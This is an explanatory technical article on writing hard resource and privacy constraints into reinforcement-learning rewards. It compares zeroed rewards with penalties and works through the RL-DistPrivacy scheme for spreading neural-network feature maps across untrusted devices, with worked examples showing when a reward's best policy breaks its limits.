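# Hard resource and privacy constraints in reinforcement learning: zeroed rewards, penalties and their effects on learning

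## Reinforcement learning, constraints and the zero-reward rule

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program (the "agent") takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers have used it to allocate limited resources, such as deciding which device in a network should run which computing task, how much power each transmitter may use, or which sewers a city should repair this year.

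Such problems nearly always come with limits. An agent that places tasks on devices, for example, may be barred from using a device that has no memory left, or from sending a task that handles private data to a stranger's device. In the basic setup, the agent learns only from a numerical reward, so the designer has to express these rules through the reward. The most direct way is to give zero reward for any placement that breaks a rule. This raises the questions of whether the behaviour that earns the most reward respects the limits, and whether an agent can find that behaviour in a reasonable amount of training.

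### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent observes a **state**, which for task placement might be the task now waiting and the room left on each device. It then picks an **action**, here a device. The **policy** is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The **reward** is the number that comes back after the action. An **episode** is one complete run from a starting state to an end point, such as the placement of one batch of tasks. The **return** is the sum of rewards from some step to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1:

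G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook overview by Murphy (2024), shows how much the discount factor γ reduces delayed rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. When episodes have a fixed, known length, γ can be 1.

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so a high reward at any single step matters only as part of that total. A placement with a low immediate reward can be the right one if it keeps a scarce device free for later. Even a placement with zero immediate reward can be worth making if it makes a high reward possible later.

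The state must also include whatever the limits depend on. If it left out the remaining memory, the same placement would earn a reward of 3 one time and 0 the next, with no difference in the state. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, Fard and Yuan (2025) train an agent to plan sewer maintenance, using a state that includes the unspent share of the budget and the condition of each sewer.

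There are two main ways to turn rewards into a policy. **Q-learning** keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm nudges the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ in the new state, and the learning rate η sets the size of each update. Reward enters only through r and then spreads backwards one step at a time. In Murphy's example, the agent moves along a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode to reach the end raises the value of the last move to 1. The second raises the value of the move before it to 0.9, and the third raises the first move to 0.81. To collect this experience, the agent must sometimes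 try actions that look inferior, usually through **epsilon-greedy** exploration. It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it picks the worse-looking action 5% of the time. The random draw can also pick forbidden actions, so even an agent with perfect estimates will keep breaking limits at some rate unless ε falls to zero or something outside the algorithm blocks those actions.

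Q-learning with a table of estimates converges to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Those values are correct for the reward as written, which may not be what the designer intended. Tables also quickly become too large to be practical. In Fard and Yuan's problem, the agent decides each year whether to maintain each sewer district, so 20 districts allow 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q from the state.

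**Policy-gradient** methods adjust the policy itself instead of a table of values. The policy has parameters, θ, that set the probability of each action. The simplest version, REINFORCE, runs an episode, computes the return that followed each action, and changes θ to make that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the return. Suppose a policy chooses device A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. The agent picks A and the return is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to θ, and the probability of A rises to about 0.525. Raw returns make the updates noisy, so most versions first subtract a **baseline**, typically an estimate of the average return from that state. An action then becomes more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. With a baseline of 1.5, the return of 2 counts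 as +0.5, and the probability rises only to about 0.506. A return of 1 would count as −0.5 and lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.494.

### Limits and preferences

Murphy describes the assumption underlying all of this, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number captures everything people mean by goals. Murphy adds that its truth depends on what one means by goals. Hard limits fit the hypothesis awkwardly because one term in a sum can make up for another.

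A **hard constraint** is a limit that the agent must never break, whatever it would gain by doing so. An action is **feasible** if it breaks no constraint in the current state. Preferences can be traded off against each other, so someone who prefers low delay and low energy use will usually accept a bit more of one for enough less of the other. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a torque limit on a robot arm. Exceeding this limit for a single step can permanently ruin the hardware, and working faster beforehand doesn't make up for that damage.

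*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation with Peak Age of Information* (2025) reports both the share of episodes in which any node breaks a power limit and the average violation rate across nodes. The two rates can differ widely, so a violation rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. If exactly one node in a 50-node network broke the limit in every episode, the first rate would be 100% and the second 2%. The first is the better measure for a hard limit, which must hold at every node, because averaging across nodes can make frequent violations look rare.

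Limits also differ in when they apply. A **per-step constraint** (much of the literature says "instantaneous") must hold at every step. A **cumulative constraint** caps a total over many steps. Fard and Yuan's planning problem has both. Spending in each year must stay between a floor and a ceiling, and spending over all the years must not exceed a total budget. A plan can respect every annual ceiling and still use up the total budget two years early.

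This distinction is separate from the one between hard limits and preferences. The total sewer budget, for example, is both cumulative and hard. The line between hard limits and preferences is less clear in the field's standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises expected reward while keeping the *expected* total of some cost within a limit. A policy that spends 80 in half its episodes and 120 in the other half meets an expected budget of 100, even though it overspends in half its episodes.

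Researchers sometimes deliberately replace a per-step limit with a limit on the discounted total. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes work that does this with voltage bounds, partly because totals are simpler to handle. This can be reasonable where equipment tolerates brief excursions. But it allows policies that the per-step bounds would rule out, since a network can leave its voltage band for a few minutes a day and still stay under a cap on the total. According to the same review, most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant.

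The conversion also works in the other direction, which is more useful for reward design. If the state records how much of a budget remains, the designer can check a cap on the total at each step by testing whether the action fits within the remaining amount. This works for a device's memory limit and for a cap on how many pieces of a private image one device may receive. The test detects the step that exceeds the cap, but not the earlier choices that left too little room for later tasks.

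### Two ways to write a limit into the reward

Let r(s, a) be the base reward, meaning what action a would earn in state s if there were no limits. For each constraint i, let Cᵢ(s, a) equal 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if the action breaks it. The **zeroed reward** is the base reward times the product of these indicators:

R(s, a) = r(s, a) × C₁(s, a) × C₂(s, a) × … × Cₘ(s, a)

*RL-DistPrivacy* (Baccour, Erbad and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to spread a neural network over small devices under memory, computation, bandwidth and privacy limits. Its reward is built on a product of terms, so if any term is zero, the whole product is zero.

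The other basic form subtracts a **penalty term**. With a weight λᵢ for each constraint,

R(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ₁(1 − C₁(s, a)) − … − λₘ(1 − Cₘ(s, a))

so each broken constraint costs a fixed amount. More general versions, such as the one that Kushwaha and colleagues write out, replace the all-or-nothing indicator with a cost that can grow with the size of the violation. *HiRL* (2026), a scheduler for edge computing (computing on machines close to the user), has a current example. For each task its reward is minus a weighted sum of delay and energy, minus a further amount α if the task fails a check such as whether the chosen machine has a compatible graphics processor. Preferences and constraint sit side by side in that formula, and only the size of α separates them.

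To see how the two forms differ, suppose an action has a base reward of 3 and there are three constraints, each with a penalty weight of 2.

| Constraints broken | Zeroed reward | Reward with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | −3 |

The penalised reward distinguishes slight violations from severe ones, which the zeroed reward does not. However, the penalised reward still gives 1 for an action that breaks a limit, which may be more than any feasible action offers at that point. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation with Peak Age of Information* describes this failure, in which an agent accepts the penalty and keeps the gain. Kushwaha and colleagues also warn that a weighted sum needs tuning and does not by itself guarantee that the constraints hold. Much of the appeal of zeroing is that it has no weight to tune.

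With a single constraint, zeroing the reward is equivalent to subtracting a penalty, because r × C equals r − r × (1 − C). When the action violates the constraint, the penalty equals the reward it would have earned, so it is 3 for an action that would have earned 3 and 100 for one that would have earned 100. The agent therefore gains nothing from the forbidden action within that step, but its reward doesn't fall below zero either.

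Zeroing the reward on failure requires a base reward that is positive for feasible actions. In *HiRL*, a successful task earns a negative reward because delay and energy use count against it, so multiplying that reward by zero on failure would make failure the highest-reward outcome. A designer starting from such a reward must first make it positive, for instance by adding a fixed bonus for each completed task.

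### The two-task example

A very small problem with two devices is enough to compare these designs by hand. Device A is trusted and has room for one task. Device B has room for two but is untrusted, meaning its owner might read whatever runs on it. Two tasks arrive in a fixed order, and the agent places each one before it sees the next, so an episode has two steps. The discount factor is 1.

Task 1 is private and may run only on A, where it earns 1. Task 2 is not private and earns 3 on A, if A is free, or 0.5 on B. An infeasible placement zeroes the reward for that step only. If the agent puts task 1 on B anyway, the task takes up one of B's two places and A stays free. If the agent sends task 2 to A when A is full, the task does not run.

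The capacity and privacy constraints are both hard. The state consists of the task now waiting and the number of places still free on each device, which is all the agent needs to tell whether a placement is feasible. The agent has two choices at each of two steps, so there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Task 1 | Task 2 | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | On A: earns 1 | On A, already full: earns nothing | Room on A |
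| A then B | On A: earns 1 | On B: earns 0.5 | None |
| B then A | On B, untrusted: earns nothing | On A: earns 3 | Privacy of task 1 |
| B then B | On B, untrusted: earns nothing | On B: earns 0.5 | Privacy of task 1 |

The limits alone determine the feasible plan. Task 1 can go only to A, which fills A and leaves B as the only place for task 2. Sending task 1 to A and task 2 to B is therefore the only plan that breaks no limit, and it is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

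## A full example: spreading a neural network over devices without exposing images

Baccour and colleagues worked through a larger version of the two-task example in full, from the privacy requirement to simulated results. Cameras watch an area and take pictures, and a neural network must classify them, for instance by recognising a face or a car. The networks that do this well are too demanding for a camera to run. VGG, the largest type in the study, has more than 144 million parameters, and a mobile device running it alone can take over 16 seconds per image. Other small devices nearby could share the work, but there is no guarantee that they can be trusted, and a device that helps to process a picture may be able to reconstruct it.

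The networks are convolutional, so each layer turns its input into a stack of **feature maps**, grids of numbers showing where in the image some pattern occurs. RL-DistPrivacy divides each layer's maps among several devices so that no single device receives enough of them to recover the picture. Together, the devices do the same arithmetic as one large machine would, so the classification is the same. The agent decides which device gets which map.

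### From an attack to a cap on each device

A hard privacy constraint needs a quantity that can be counted, and Baccour and colleagues found one by attacking their own scheme. They assume that the camera is trustworthy and that every other device follows the protocol but tries to recover the image, without knowing the weights of the layers before its own.

The attacking device first takes part in many classifications and stores the maps it receives. It then trains an **inverse network** to reconstruct the original images from those maps, minimizing the average squared difference between its output and the originals. Finally, it gives the network the maps of a new, private picture to reconstruct. Training needs some original images, and the experiments gave the attacker images of the same kind as the victim's, which makes the attack stronger.

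The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely a reconstructed image matches the original, where 1 means they are identical. These are the average scores for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, in a network with six convolutional layers. They first appeared in *DistPrivacy* by Baccour, Erbad and colleagues (2020).

| Maps on one device | First layer (64 maps) | Middle layer (128 maps) | Deep layer (128 maps) |
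|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A device that receives all 64 maps of the first layer can reproduce the photograph almost perfectly, but with eight maps it reconstructs an image that a person can't make out.

To turn the scores into a constraint, the designer chooses the highest SSIM to tolerate and finds how many maps a device can hold without exceeding it. For a tolerance of 0.4, Baccour and colleagues set the caps at 8, 16 and 32 maps in the three layers, so the first two layers each need at least eight devices and the deep layer needs at least four. The deep layer's cap is slightly too loose, since 32 maps there score 0.41. Beyond a certain depth, even the full set of maps scores below the tolerance, so the cap no longer applies.

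Reading the scores before training also shows whether the limit is achievable, which is much better than finding out from an agent that never earns any reward. For pictures of cars, four maps from the first layer score 0.69 and two maps score 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.4 means a cap of two. For faces, one layer of VGG19 (a 19-layer version of VGG) never scores below 0.45, however few maps the attacker holds. Applied strictly, a tolerance of 0.4 would therefore rule out placing that layer on any untrusted device.

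The cap also depends on the attack used to derive it. In *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026), an attacker that combined maps from several consecutive layers raised the average SSIM on CIFAR-10 by 12.3%.

### The other limits and the decision problem

The maps assigned to each device must also fit in its memory, the multiplications they require must stay within its computing capacity, and the data it exchanges must stay within its bandwidth. Under the single-assignment rule, exactly one device computes each map. The camera keeps the first and last layers, so neither the picture nor the final classification reaches another device. Fully connected layers, whose outputs are much harder to invert, go whole to one device. If the input to the first fully connected layer would expose the image, as happens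 with small networks, the camera computes that layer too.

Within those limits, the aim is to minimize latency, the time from picture to classification. Devices work on a layer in parallel, so the layer takes as long as its slowest device. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so in practice exact methods become far too slow as the problem grows. On a desktop computer, Baccour and colleagues needed 15 minutes to find the optimum for one request to LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Three requests took an hour and ten took five hours. The exact method also has to know all the requests in advance, whereas a trained agent can decide as they arrive.

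At each step the agent places one map. The state identifies the network, the layer and the map. It also includes the memory, computation and bandwidth left on each device, the work already assigned to each device, and the devices that processed the previous layer. To put these values on one scale, Baccour and colleagues reduce the resource and privacy entries to flags that are 1 if the device has room and can take another map without breaking the cap, and 0 otherwise.

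These flags nearly identify which placements are feasible, which must make learning much easier. But a device with room for one more map looks the same to the agent as one with room for fifty, so the agent has little basis for saving scarce capacity.

The action is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per device, where a 1 means that the device gets the map. With six devices, 0 1 0 0 0 0 sends the map to the second. Only 6 of the 64 possible lists contain exactly one 1, so the reward has to test for single assignment. If the action were just a device number, the agent could not break that rule and the test would be unnecessary.

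In each episode, the agent places one layer. This keeps episodes short, but total reward resets to zero each time, so it doesn't reflect how a placement affects later layers. An agent that fills the best devices early loses no reward in that episode, even if the memory it uses makes the next layer impossible to place.

### What a violation earns

Baccour and colleagues define three indicators. C₁ is 1 if the action names exactly one device. C₂ is 1 if that device has enough memory, computation and bandwidth. C₃ is 1 if the device stays within its privacy cap. The reward for the step is

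R = C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × max(1, σ × n)

where n is the number of maps from this layer that the chosen device holds, counting the new one, and σ is a setting that the designer chooses. (The original formula writes n as a double sum over devices and steps.) As in the two-task example, a violation cancels the reward for that step only, a design known here as **per-step zeroing**. With σ = 0, every feasible placement earns exactly 1.

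The formula doesn't include latency, although low latency is the whole objective. The accompanying text adds latency as a separate penalty. The training algorithm first checks that the action selects exactly one device. If it does, the algorithm subtracts the delay d of sending the data to that device and processing the map there. It then tests all three constraints and, if they hold, adds max(1, σ × n). Because the algorithm subtracts the delay before testing the constraints, the agent is penalized for the delay even when the placement breaks a resource or privacy limit.

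| Action | Formula | Algorithm as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, first map on that device | 1 | 1 − d |
| Device lacks resources | 0 | −d |
| Device exceeds its privacy cap | 0 | −d |
| No device named, or several | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm combines a zeroed reward with a penalty term whose size does not depend on the harm. It penalizes exposing an image to a fast device less than exposing it to a slow one. An action that names no device, or several, scores better than either exposure.

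This ordering can cause trouble, depending on the unit of time. Suppose a map takes 20 milliseconds. If the program measures time in seconds, a feasible placement earns 0.98, a privacy violation earns −0.02 and an action that names no device earns 0, so a feasible placement is still the best choice. If the program measures time in milliseconds, the same three actions earn −19, −20 and 0, and the best policy is to place nothing. The formula alone doesn't have this problem because it never gives a feasible placement a negative reward.

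The algorithm's ordering is arguably better than the formula's in one case, when no feasible device exists. The formula then gives every action a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer a harmless failure to a leak. Under the algorithm, the agent's best remaining choice is to name no device, which amounts to declining the request.

Baccour and colleagues add a further term, β, that applies as soon as the agent chooses a weaker device. The devices that process one layer must send their output to the next, so a slow device delays the next layer. That delay falls in the next episode, where it can't count against the choice that caused it. The text describes β as a penalty and the settings list it as 0.5, but the algorithm adds it with a plus sign, so its intended sign is unclear.

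If the program added 0.5 for a weak device, the agent would receive a reward of about 0.48 for breaking the privacy cap on that device in the 20-millisecond example. If the program stores β as −0.5, the reward for the same violation is −0.52. The printed line also sits in a loop over all the devices, with β outside the factor that selects the chosen one, so a literal implementation would add the same total whichever single device the agent picked. The intention is clear enough, but anyone reusing this reward should rewrite the penalty with a minus sign and apply it only to the chosen device.

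### The bonus for reusing a device

The factor max(1, σ × n) rewards the agent for returning to a device it has already used. Take σ = 1 and a layer of eight maps, with a cap of at least eight. If the agent puts them all on one device, the first map earns 1, the second earns 2, and so on:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 36

If the agent spreads the eight maps over eight devices, each map is the first on its device and the total is 8. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Baccour and colleagues used, the totals are about 28.5 for one device and 6.7 for eight, so the incentive to use a single device is nearly as strong as without discounting.

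They wanted this effect because using fewer devices means less data travels between them, which matters for networks with heavy transmission needs. Zeroing the reward limits the bonus. With a cap of eight, a ninth map on a device would earn nothing, so the agent has to open a new device. But the highest-reward placements then fill devices up to the privacy limit. The reward peaks at the last map allowed and drops to zero at the next, so a small error in the agent's estimates there is enough to break the cap.

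The bonus also works against the objective. If each map takes one unit of time on identical devices and transmission is ignored, eight maps take eight units on one device but only one unit when spread over eight devices. The delay term in the algorithm doesn't correct for this, because it penalizes the time for each map separately, for a total of eight units either way. The agent therefore has no incentive to use devices in parallel, even with the bonus switched off.

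Baccour and colleagues compared the agent with the exact optimum on ten LeNet requests and ten devices. At a tolerated SSIM of 0.8, the optimum had much lower latency than the agent, although it sent more data between devices. At 0.6, the two were close. The researchers explain that the optimiser uses as many devices as it can, and that the stricter privacy level of 0.6 forces the agent to spread its maps as well.

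The rewards fit that explanation. In LeNet's second convolutional layer, a device holding eight maps can reconstruct the digit with an SSIM of 0.73, while a device holding four can't recover anything usable. At a tolerance of 0.8, the agent may therefore put all eight maps on one device and earn 36. At 0.6 that placement isn't allowed, and the most the agent can earn is 20, by putting four maps on each of two devices, which work in parallel. Much of the gap at 0.8 is probably due to the reward and would remain however long the agent trained, because the slower placement earns the higher reward.

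In the same study, RL-DistPrivacy at a tolerance of 0.4 cut latency by 30% for LeNet, 70% for the CIFAR network and 40% for mixed requests, compared with a scheme that gives whole layers to single devices. Spreading the feature maps also protected the image, but it increased data traffic for the larger networks.

The published settings appear to turn the bonus on (σ = 1) for LeNet and for the CIFAR network at the two looser privacy levels, and off (σ = 0) for the CIFAR network at 0.4, for VGG and for mixed requests. This is a little strange, since Baccour and colleagues justify the bonus by VGG's transmission needs. With the bonus off, the hardest tests used something close to a plain zeroed reward, with 1 for a feasible map and the delay subtracted.

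### Training and results

The simulated system had ten cameras and 70 helper devices: 50 Raspberry Pi boards with 1 GB of memory and 20 LG Nexus phones with 2 GB. The agent used deep Q-learning. It acted at random for the first 1,000 episodes, after which the exploration rate ε decayed slowly. Baccour and colleagues kept ε above zero so that the agent could detect changes in the network.

That choice has a drawback because random placements can break limits. For example, if ε settled at 0.01, the chance of placing all 64 maps of a layer without a random draw would be 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%.

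The agent often broke the limits early in training, but its reward then rose and levelled off for every type of network. The reward took longest to level off for LeNet. Baccour and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's few layers and maps, which give the agent less practice per request. VGG has about ten times as many maps as the CIFAR network, and it converged faster. In another test, ten of 20 devices left partway through training. The reward dropped sharply if they left after 5,000 episodes and much less if they left after 10,000, and the agent recovered quickly in both cases.

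After training, the agent met every limit in more than 90% of episodes, for all the networks. An episode is only one layer, though, and a camera needs the whole request to go through. Counted by request, the shares were lower for the harder cases:

| Type of request | Requests that met every limit |
|---|---|
| LeNet | 90% |
| CIFAR network | 90% |
| Mixed | 72% |
| VGG | 65% |

If each of the 17 layers of the CIFAR network failed independently 10% of the time, only about 17% of requests would get through without a failure. The actual figure was 90%, so either single layers failed far less often or the failures were concentrated in a few requests. Privacy depends on the whole request, because one exposed layer is enough to expose the picture.

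For a hard constraint, 65% is poor, and 90% isn't good either. Baccour and colleagues attribute the VGG failures to capacity, because VGG needs more memory and computation than the available devices can always provide. When they can't, the agent either uses whatever resources exist and ignores the privacy cap, or respects the cap and assigns maps to devices that have no room.

One of these outcomes exposes a picture from the owner's camera, while the other only leaves it unclassified. The reward is 0 for both, and the published success rates combine them, so readers can't tell how many of the failed requests leaked an image. A designer who cares about the difference would have to report privacy violations separately from shortages and give the agent an explicit option to decline a request.

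The capacity explanation is plausible because the earlier greedy method, which involves no learning, also rejected requests when capacity was short. Baccour and colleagues found in 2020 that it rejected 29% of requests at a tolerance of 0.4 when 70% of the devices were tiny or had nearly as little capacity, and that it served all requests once at least half the devices were powerful.

Capacity can't be the only cause, however. With mixed requests at 0.4, Baccour and colleagues found that about 50 devices were enough, and that adding more made the agent's decisions less accurate. An extra device can't make a feasible request infeasible, since the agent can ignore it, so the decline must come from learning. They attribute it to the larger number of possible actions. Separating the two causes for VGG would require knowing how many of the failed requests had a feasible placement, and exact optimisation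 is too slow to determine that at this scale.

### Comparison with a method that checks first

The greedy method from 2020 is the most informative comparison, because it handles constraints in a completely different way. For each map it ranks the devices by a weighted sum of delay (weight 0.7) and the inverse of available bandwidth (weight 0.3). It then goes down the ranking until it finds a device that passes the memory, computation, bandwidth and privacy tests. If none does, it rejects the request. (The privacy test as printed counts only the maps a device already holds and accepts a count equal to the cap, which would let one map too many through. The new map belongs in the count.)

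For mixed requests at a tolerance of 0.4, the agent had lower latency than the greedy method and a rejection rate of 28%, compared with 40%. Baccour and colleagues credit the agent's ability to anticipate what each layer will need. The greedy method had slightly lower latency for LeNet and the CIFAR network, because planning adds little on such easy problems and the agent still made occasional random placements.

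The agent's 28% rejection rate may include more than refusals. It matches the share left over when 72% of mixed requests meet every limit, although the 72% is an average over three privacy levels. If both numbers describe the same failures, some of the agent's "rejections" are placements that broke a limit, possibly the privacy cap. In that case, the greedy method's 40% might well be preferable, because when that method fails, it refuses the request.

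The comparison also does not isolate the effect of zeroing the reward. The agent and the greedy method differ in how they plan as well as in how they treat limits, and the whole-layer scheme has no privacy limit. Baccour and colleagues did not train an agent with a fixed penalty instead of the zero, or one that could choose only among feasible devices. The study shows that an agent can learn a fair amount from this kind of reward, but a different reward might have done better or worse on the same 70 devices.

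### Earlier and later versions

The group worked on the problem both before and after RL-DistPrivacy. Its greedy method appeared in 2020, and *RL-PDNN* introduced reinforcement learning in 2021.

In 2024, Baccour, Erbad and colleagues moved from one agent to many in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for privacy-aware distributed CNN in heterogeneous IoT surveillance systems*. A single agent has to know every camera's network, and the networks themselves can reveal private information, so each source of images distributes its own network, competing with the others for devices while cooperating on privacy. The agents performed about as well as a single agent and protected privacy better than agents that each learned independently by Q-learning.

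In a later paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Aware Edge-Device Collaborative DNN Inference*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) weigh SSIM leakage against energy use instead of setting a limit on it. They constrain only average delay, and enforce that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier (a penalty weight that adjusts itself during training).

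## Checking that the zeroed reward has the right best policy

Training moves an agent towards the policy with the highest expected return. A designer can therefore check a reward before training by working out which policy that is. If that policy breaks a limit, more training will make the agent break it more reliably. RL-DistPrivacy is too large to solve exactly, but the two-task example has only four plans, which are enough to show most of the ways a zeroed reward can fail.

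### The two-task example under each scope of zeroing

In that example, private task 1 earns a reward of 1 on the trusted device A, which has room for only one task. Task 2 then earns 3 on A or 0.5 on the untrusted device B. Besides per-step zeroing, the designer could use **rest-of-episode zeroing**, which cancels all rewards from the violating step onward, or **whole-episode zeroing**, which cancels every reward in the episode.

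| Plan | Per-step | Rest-of-episode | Whole-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A then B (feasible) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B then A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B then B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under per-step zeroing, the best plan is B then A, which exposes the private task. Sending task 1 to B, the untrusted device, gives up a reward of 1 but keeps A free for task 2, which earns 3. Zeroing cancels only the reward in the step that breaks the limit, so the agent keeps the 3 it earns one step later. Q-learning would converge to a value of 3 for sending task 1 to B and 1.5 for sending it to A.

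Discounting reduces the value of the later reward, but not enough to prevent the violation. With discount factor γ, B then A is worth 3γ and the feasible plan is worth 1 + 0.5γ, so the agent prefers the violation whenever γ is above 0.4, and Baccour and colleagues used 0.95.

The failure depends on unequal rewards, because the more rewards differ between tasks, the more an agent can gain by sacrificing a low-reward task for a high-reward one. In RL-DistPrivacy with the reuse bonus off, every feasible map earns about 1, so an agent gains almost nothing by giving up one map's reward to save one place for another map.

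Under rest-of-episode zeroing, the feasible plan is best here only because of the order in which the tasks arrive. If task 2 comes first, the agent can put it on A and earn 3 without breaking any limit. The private task then cannot be placed without a violation, because A is full and B is untrusted. That violation falls on the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. The total is 3, compared with 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the feasible plan, and only whole-episode zeroing would remove the 3.

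If nothing in the problem is random and some feasible plan has a positive total, the best policy under whole-episode zeroing always obeys the limits, because any plan that breaks a limit earns 0. Randomness removes this guarantee. Suppose a risky policy earns 3 in nine episodes out of ten and breaks a limit in the tenth through bad luck, while a safe policy always earns 1.5. The risky policy has the higher average, 2.7. To make the safe policy better, the designer would need a penalty of more than 12 for each violation.

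The wider scopes also require more information in the state. For rest-of-episode zeroing, the state must show whether a violation has already happened, unless the episode ends there. Whole-episode zeroing also cancels rewards earned before the violation, so the program must either hold all rewards until the end or subtract the running total when a violation occurs. Either way, the state should include the running total.

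### When the base reward is negative

When the base reward is negative, as in HiRL, zeroing the reward for infeasible placements makes them earn more than feasible ones. The two-task example shows how large a bonus is needed to fix this. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of time on A and 2 on B, and the reward is minus the time. An infeasible placement still earns 0.

| Plan | Per-step zeroing | With a constant k added to each feasible step | With k = 3 |
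|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | −1 | k − 1 | 2 |
| A then B (feasible) | −3 | 2k − 3 | 3 |
| B then A | −1 | k − 1 | 2 |
| B then B | −2 | k − 2 | 1 |

The feasible plan now earns the least of the four, because it is the only one in which both tasks count and so both add a time cost. Wider zeroing scopes don't fix this. Under whole-episode zeroing, the feasible plan earns −3 and every other plan earns 0.

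Adding a constant k to the reward of every feasible step fixes this when 2k − 3 > k − 1, that is, when k > 2. A task on B takes a time of 2, so the fix works when even the slowest feasible placement has a positive reward.

Positive rewards are not always enough. Every feasible placement in the original example had a positive reward, but per-step zeroing still favoured the privacy violation. Adding a constant k to the reward for each feasible placement can fix that case too. The feasible plan then earns 1.5 + 2k and B then A earns 3 + k, so the feasible plan earns more if k is greater than 1.5.

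### The penalty hidden in a zero

The constant works because it acts as a penalty. A step that pays r + k when the action is feasible and 0 when it is not can be rewritten as

k + (r if the action is feasible, −k if it is not)

The agent receives the first k at every step, whatever it does. Over an episode of T steps, this adds up to Tk, or k(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) with discounting. The sum is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change how they rank. With a fixed number of steps and a constant k, per-step zeroing therefore ranks policies exactly as a **replacement penalty** of k would, meaning a reward of −k in place of whatever the violating action would have earned.

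Zeroing therefore does have a weight to tune, the level of the feasible rewards, though a designer may not think of it as a weight. Adding a completion bonus to make those rewards positive also sets the penalty for a violation, and adding nothing sets that penalty to zero.

In RL-DistPrivacy, for example, with the reuse bonus off and the extra term for weak devices ignored, the algorithm ranks placements exactly as if the agent received −d each time, where d is the delay, and a further −1 for breaking the privacy cap. Exposing a map this way therefore lowers the reward as much as one unit of delay, in whatever unit the program uses.

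The penalty in this algorithm differs from the replacement penalty because the agent still receives −d for the placement that broke the cap. An ordinary penalty term also keeps the base reward and subtracts λ from it. If a forbidden action would have earned 100, a penalty term of 5 gives a reward of 95, while a replacement penalty of 5 gives −5.

The two forms therefore require penalties of different sizes. Suppose task 1 in the two-task example would earn 2 on B without limits. To make the feasible plan best, a replacement penalty on the B-then-A plan has to exceed 1.5. A penalty term has to exceed 3.5, because it must also cancel the 2 that the agent keeps. Switching from one form to the other therefore requires recalculating the size.

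The equivalence fails when the number of steps can vary, because Tk then differs between policies. Suppose a message can reach its destination in two hops or in five, both routes are feasible, and each hop's delay reduces the reward by 1. With a replacement penalty, the routes earn −2 and −5, so the agent takes the short one. With zeroing and k = 3, each feasible hop earns 2, so the routes earn 4 and 10, and the agent takes the long one. The designer can avoid this by adding the constant once for each delivered message, or by continuing to give k for idle steps until a fixed time. With the second method and a fixed time of five steps, the short route would earn 4 + 9 = 13 and the long one 10.

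Ending an episode at a violation also shortens it, so the agent loses k for the violating step and for every step that would have followed. In a ten-step episode with k = 3, the agent loses 30 in constants for a violation at the first step but only 3 for one at the last. This is why rest-of-episode zeroing was weakest against late violations in the reversed example.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

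Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) study a general form of this design in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. An **early-terminated decision process** is the original problem, except that the agent moves to a dead-end state and receives a final reward, rₑ, as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds its limit. With rₑ = 0, this is the same as rest-of-episode zeroing.

They prove that the best policy of the altered problem is also the best policy of the constrained one, provided that rₑ is low enough. A policy that never breaks the limit earns the same in both problems, because termination never happens. A policy that does break it earns what it collects up to that point, plus rₑ. The condition is therefore

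best return of a policy that obeys the limit > best return a violator can collect before termination + rₑ

In the two-task example in its original order, rₑ = 0 is enough. With the order reversed, an agent that breaks the limit collects 3 and the feasible plan earns 1.5, so rₑ has to be below −1.5. In the version with negative rewards, an agent can end the episode at once by sending task 1 to B, which avoids the −3 of the feasible plan, so rₑ has to be below −3. A designer therefore needs to estimate how much reward an agent could collect before it breaks a limit. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If results are partly random, the agent will again weigh a small risk of termination against the reward.

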